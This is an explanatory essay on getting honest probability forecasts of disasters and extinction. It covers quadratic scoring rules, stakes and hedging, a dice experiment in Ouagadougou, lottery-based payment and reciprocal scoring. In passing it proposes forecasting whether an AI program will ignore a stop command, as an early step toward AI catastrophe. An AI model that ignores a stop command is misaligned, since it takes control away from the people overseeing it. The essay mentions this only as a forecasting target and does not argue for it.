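Researchers should decide in advance how to handle answers of 0%, whose log-odds are minus infinity. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a study of AI models' judgments, raises every answer below 0.5% to 0.5% before converting it. That is harmless when the true values are moderate, but in a study of rare failures it would turn 0.3%, 0.01% and 0% into the same answer and erase the difference the researchers were looking for. With a much lower bound, a handful of people who write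 "1 in a trillion" would dominate the average. Researchers should try several bounds, compare the medians as well, and count how many people in each group answered 0%. The count is useful because a terrible consequence may make some people unwilling to rule the failure out, even if it barely changes the estimates of people who already take it seriously.

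## Rewarding accuracy when the forecaster would suffer the outcome

Careful wording makes clear what a forecaster should estimate but gives her no reason to be accurate. An organiser can give her a reason by paying her more the closer her probability comes to what happens. This works for next week's rain, but less well if she lives on the low island and is forecasting the rise in sea level, because a flood would also change how much she needs the money.

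### How a quadratic score works

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her expected payment does best by stating her judged probability. The best-known example is the quadratic rule. If q is the stated probability and the most she can earn is $100, the rule pays

$100 × [1 − (1 − q)²] if the event happens, and
$100 × (1 − q²) if it does not.

Suppose she believes that the event has a 10% chance.

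| She states | Payment if it happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $90.00 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $91.00 |
| 25% | $43.75 | $93.75 | $88.75 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75.00 |

A forecaster earns the most on average by stating the probability she believes, but a small exaggeration loses her little. If she believes p and states q, she earns $100 × (q − p)² less on average than if she had stated p. Saying 5% when she believes 2% loses her an average of nine cents, so even a slight wish to sound a warning could be enough for her to keep exaggerating by three points.

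Most people also dislike risk, which distorts their forecasts even when the event is harmless. Stating 50% guarantees $75, so a cautious forecaster will accept a lower expected payment in return for less risk. She shifts her forecasts toward 50%, overstating low probabilities and understating high ones. An organiser who saw only her forecasts of rare disasters might mistake the overstatement for a severity effect.

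### When money is worth more after the flood

In 1988 the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler described a further problem, which arises when a forecaster has a stake in the event, meaning that her wealth depends on it whatever the organiser pays her. Her bets and scores then reflect both how likely she thinks the event is and how much she would value money if it happened.

Suppose she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the sea rises. Let p be her judged probability and x the price of the ticket. Let m be the value to her of an extra dollar if the sea rises, relative to its value if it does not. The ticket gains her 1 − x dollars if the sea rises and loses her x dollars otherwise, so she is indifferent to buying it when

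p × m × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × x

Solving for x gives the probability that her betting reveals:

revealed probability = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

A small payment under the quadratic rule leads to the same formula. The bet multiplies her odds by m, so it reveals her belief if m is 1.

| Value of money if the event happens (m) | Revealed by someone who believes 10% | Revealed by someone who believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
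| 3 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

An m of 3 is not far-fetched. Take an islander who owns $300,000, of which $200,000 is her house, and suppose that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person owns. If the sea takes the house, she has a third of her former wealth, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her. She would pay up to 25 cents for the ticket. Her counterpart on the cliffs, who also believes 10%, would pay 10 cents. Anyone who compared their bets would find a severity effect of 15 points, larger than in any of the experiments on severity alone, although the two women believe the same thing and neither has exaggerated. The ticket is simply a form of insurance for the woman on the low island. (The asymmetric loss explanation concerns unpaid answers and needs no payment to work.)

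Money can also be worth less after a disaster. If the shops are under water, a dollar may buy nothing, and m falls below 1. If nobody survives to spend the winnings, m is 0. A forecaster who cares only about her winnings would then pay nothing for the ticket, whether she thinks the probability of the disaster is 1% or 90%.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's 1999 chapter *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which shares its title with the 1988 article, compares scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes (tickets like the one above). When the forecaster has no stake in the outcome, the revealed probability approaches the true belief as the payments shrink towards zero. All three procedures can give a wrong answer if the forecaster does have a stake. Smaller payments don't fix this, because the formula already assumes that the bet is tiny compared with the loss.

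If the organiser knew m, he could reverse the formula and turn 25% back into 10%. To work out m, he would need to know what the islander owns, what she has insured and how she would feel about money after losing her home. Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that methods based on how people trade money between outcomes can't recover beliefs without bias when the experimenter doesn't observe the stakes, even if he knows how much people value money and can run several experiments. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) offers a design for people whose preferences depend on which event occurs, provided they obey the axioms of expected utility. But no design based on payments can help if no payment would matter to the islander once the event had happened.

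### Hedging with the forecast

Hedging means taking one position to offset the risk of another. The islander hedges when she states 25%, because she accepts a lower score if the sea doesn't rise in return for a higher one if it does. A forecaster who would profit from the rise, say by selling boats, would hedge in the opposite direction and state a lower probability than she believes.

If she can also bet elsewhere, her forecast may contain no information about her own belief. Suppose a market sells $1 tickets on the rise for eight cents each, and she can buy as many as she wants. She will keep buying until another ticket is no longer worth its price, which happens when p × m × 0.92 = (1 − p) × 0.08. Putting this into the formula gives a revealed probability of 8%. An islander who believes 5% will buy a few tickets and one who believes 10% will buy many, but both will then tell the organiser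 8%, the market's price.

Armantier and Treich prove this result for all standard proper scoring rules in *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2013). It applies over a range of beliefs in which the forecaster bets some but not all of her money.

#### An experiment with dice in Burkina Faso

Armantier and Treich also tested the theory on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou in June 2009. Each person considered 30 events that could result from rolling two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments, each calculated from the quadratic rule for a different stated probability. The experimenter then drew one event, rolled the dice and paid people according to their choice for that event. The maximum payment was 4,000 CFA francs (about $9) in the control group and 40,000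 francs in the high-payment group, which was slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary.

| Group | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Answers too close to 50% |
| High payments | All payments ten times as large | Answers even closer to 50% |
| Hypothetical payments | A flat fee, whatever people chose | Answers closer to the truth but noisier |
| Stakes | A bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred | Lower answers for likely events, especially with the larger bonus |
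| Hedging | A chance to bet up to 2,000 francs on the event, at one of two rates | Higher bets but lower answers for likely events |

People with a stake adjusted their answers in the predicted direction but not far enough. With the smaller bonus, answers should in theory be too high when the true probability is below 25% and too low when it is above. For the simplest events, the switch actually came at about 43%. With the larger bonus, all answers should have been too low, but people still overstated probabilities below about 39%. The hedgers also didn't give a constant answer over any range, although their answers did become less sensitive to the true probability.

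These results show that a stake can distort paid forecasts, but they are weak evidence about disasters. The theory predicts that people who stand to lose money if an event happens will report higher probabilities for it, but the experiment didn't test this because every stake was a bonus. The bonuses also made no obvious difference for the least likely events. An organiser therefore can't use this experiment to correct a forecast such as a 1% chance of a flood.

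The result for hypothetical payments is more useful. Armantier and Treich suggest that not paying for accuracy may be better for someone who would accept noisier answers in exchange for less bias. Averaging many people's answers reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they share.

### Paying in lottery tickets

In theory, an organiser can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster who states 10% then receives a 19% chance of winning $100 if the event happens and a 99% chance if it does not. Since she ends up with either $100 or nothing, she does best by maximising her chance of winning, however risk-averse she is. Armantier and Treich note that other researchers have doubted whether the method works in practice. It may also be less necessary when people describe a range of possible values, such as how far the sea will rise, instead of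 giving a single probability. According to Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, theoretical work suggests that attitudes to risk distort such answers surprisingly little.

The economist Edi Karni proposed a related mechanism in 2009. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends explaining such mechanisms as a list of simple choices. In each row, the forecaster chooses between two ways of winning the same prize:

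- $100 if the sea rises
- $100 with a known chance, which is 1% in the first row, 2% in the second and so on

The organiser picks a row at random and gives her what she chose there. Someone who believes the chance is 10% should choose the sea up to row 10 and the known chance after that. If she pretends to believe 25%, she will choose the sea in row 20, and if that row is picked she will have a 10% chance of winning when she could have had 20%. If she pretends to believe 5%, she will choose the known chance in row 7, and if that row is picked she will have a 7% chance when the sea would have given her 10%. According to *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, the mechanism assumes little more than that people prefer a higher chance of the larger prize.

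People must still understand the procedure. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions that Karni proposed, "declarative" and "clock", and finds that the clock version measures beliefs more accurately when enough participants are naive about the procedure.

Neither method solves the islander's problem, because $100 is worth more to her after a flood. Let m now be the value of winning the prize if the sea rises, relative to its value if it does not. Betting on the sea is worth p × m to her. A known chance r pays out whether or not the sea rises, so it is worth r × (p·m + 1 − p). The two are equal when

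r = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

This is the same formula as for the ticket. With a belief of 10% and an m of 3, she switches at 25%. Armantier and Treich point out that lottery payments would work in theory if the stake also came in lottery tickets. Experimenters can arrange this in a laboratory, but not when the stake is a house.

### Changing the forecaster or the question

An alternative is to ask someone whose fortune doesn't depend on the event. A hydrologist in another country has an m of 1 for the low island, so Karni's mechanism would reveal her belief. Armantier and Treich raise two objections. A person with no stake had no reason to learn about the event beforehand, and she may acquire a stake afterwards, for example by betting on it. For a flood, the organiser can address both by hiring a professional and forbidding her to bet. But a war or a financial crash could affect every qualified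 forecaster, and extinction would affect everyone.

An organiser can also ask about events that will be settled soon instead of the disaster itself. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that a program will ignore a stop command in the next twelve months. The outcome would hardly change what a dollar is worth to them, so an ordinary score works. Forecasters who do well on many such questions have at least shown that they can judge evidence.

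According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, distinguishing consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 questions, and its author needed nine months of formal forecasting to build such a record. Errors at low probabilities are particularly hard to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% probability to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 1%. She expects four to happen, but about one will. If 4% were right, there would still be about a 9% chance of one or none happening, so even this record wouldn't prove that she exaggerates.

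A good record on minor events also can't show how she responds to terrible ones. She may be accurate about stop commands and still add three points when the question is about extinction. Someone must also judge how informative the minor event is about the disaster, and nobody will score that forecast. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues accept that better forecasting may help only with planning one to five years ahead, but argue that even this could save an enormous number of lives.

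### Rewarding a prediction of other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a version in which an organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she comes. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

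Rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer can encourage honest forecasts. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate, without talking to each other, how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does careful work, and expect careful people to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing that work too and reporting the result.

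Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. After exclusions, 1,284 people, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. In one group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five closest to the forecasts of an expert panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random. The table gives the median error on a standardised scale.

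| What earned the prize | Error in the central forecast | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring was almost exactly as good as scoring against reality, and clearly better than no incentive. It was slightly but significantly worse (p = .03) when people also had to say how high or low the quantity might go. That matters here because a catastrophe is usually at the extreme end of such a range. Few people would have had strong feelings about most of the ten questions, and anyone could look up recent figures for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people predict each other's forecasts of an unprecedented event.

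#### Errors that everyone expects

Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so agreement between the two groups isn't independent evidence that they are right. This is a particular weakness when severity may have raised the estimates. Suppose every forecaster privately believes the chance of extinction is 2%, but expects the others to say 5% because nobody wants to seem complacent. Each will earn the most by saying 5%, and the two groups will agree perfectly. If they expected ridicule for high estimates, they might all say 0.5% instead.

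Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with excellent records have no reason to expect bias from each other. This is persuasive for questions about elections and oil prices, which are the kind the forecasters earned those records on, but less so for extinction, because nobody has a record of forecasting it.

They also acknowledge that forecasters have a reason to ignore evidence that the other group won't have. They propose using large groups whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole group will miss it only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. But an engineer who has seen a confidential test of an AI system can't assume that anyone in the other group knows about it, and she would earn more by leaving out what may be the best evidence anyone has. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers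 in advance, though the organiser can make this harder by keeping the membership secret.

### Which methods work for extinction

Any reward that forecasters can collect only if humanity survives encourages them to forecast survival. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who would die if the event happened does best by stating 0%, which pays the full $100 whenever she is alive to collect it. A reputation for accuracy creates the same incentive. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% gains an average of only 24 cents by stating 0%, so a modest wish to be honest would outweigh it.

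Paying the forecaster in advance doesn't make the bet a reliable test of her belief. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried forecaster $100 today, and she must repay $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, she should accept if she thinks extinction is more than 50% likely. But if she can borrow $100 from a bank at 5% interest, she will owe only $163 after ten years, and extinction would cancel that debt too. The loan is better for her however likely she thinks extinction is, so we can't infer her belief from her refusal of the bet.

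Questions that can never be scored pose a different problem. For example, nobody will find out how many people a pandemic would have killed under a policy that the government rejected. The organiser therefore won't know how much to pay the forecaster, even though she will be alive to collect the money.

| Method | Disaster that people survive | Extinction | Outcome that nobody can ever score |
|---|---|---|---|
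| Quadratic score or bet | Works if money keeps its value and people are indifferent to risk | Fails, because it rewards 0% | Fails |
| Lottery tickets or Karni's mechanism | Works if the forecaster has no stake | Fails | Fails |
| Forecaster without a stake | Works if she is paid suitably and can't bet elsewhere | Fails, because nobody qualifies | Fails |
| Short-term substitute | Works for the substitute | Works for the substitute, but not for its link to extinction | Works for the substitute, but not for its link to the outcome |
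| Reciprocal scoring | Works, apart from errors that people expect each other to make | Same | Same |

An organiser who wants a probability of extinction from AI can score forecasts of the early steps towards it, such as an AI ignoring a stop command, against what happens. For the later steps, he can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards each forecaster for predicting another group's answer, and also ask her privately, without payment, what she believes herself. If she predicts that the other group will say 5% but privately answers 2%, he should ask what she thinks the others have got wrong. If both answers are 5%, she may be right, or the severity of extinction may have raised both her own estimate and her prediction of theirs.
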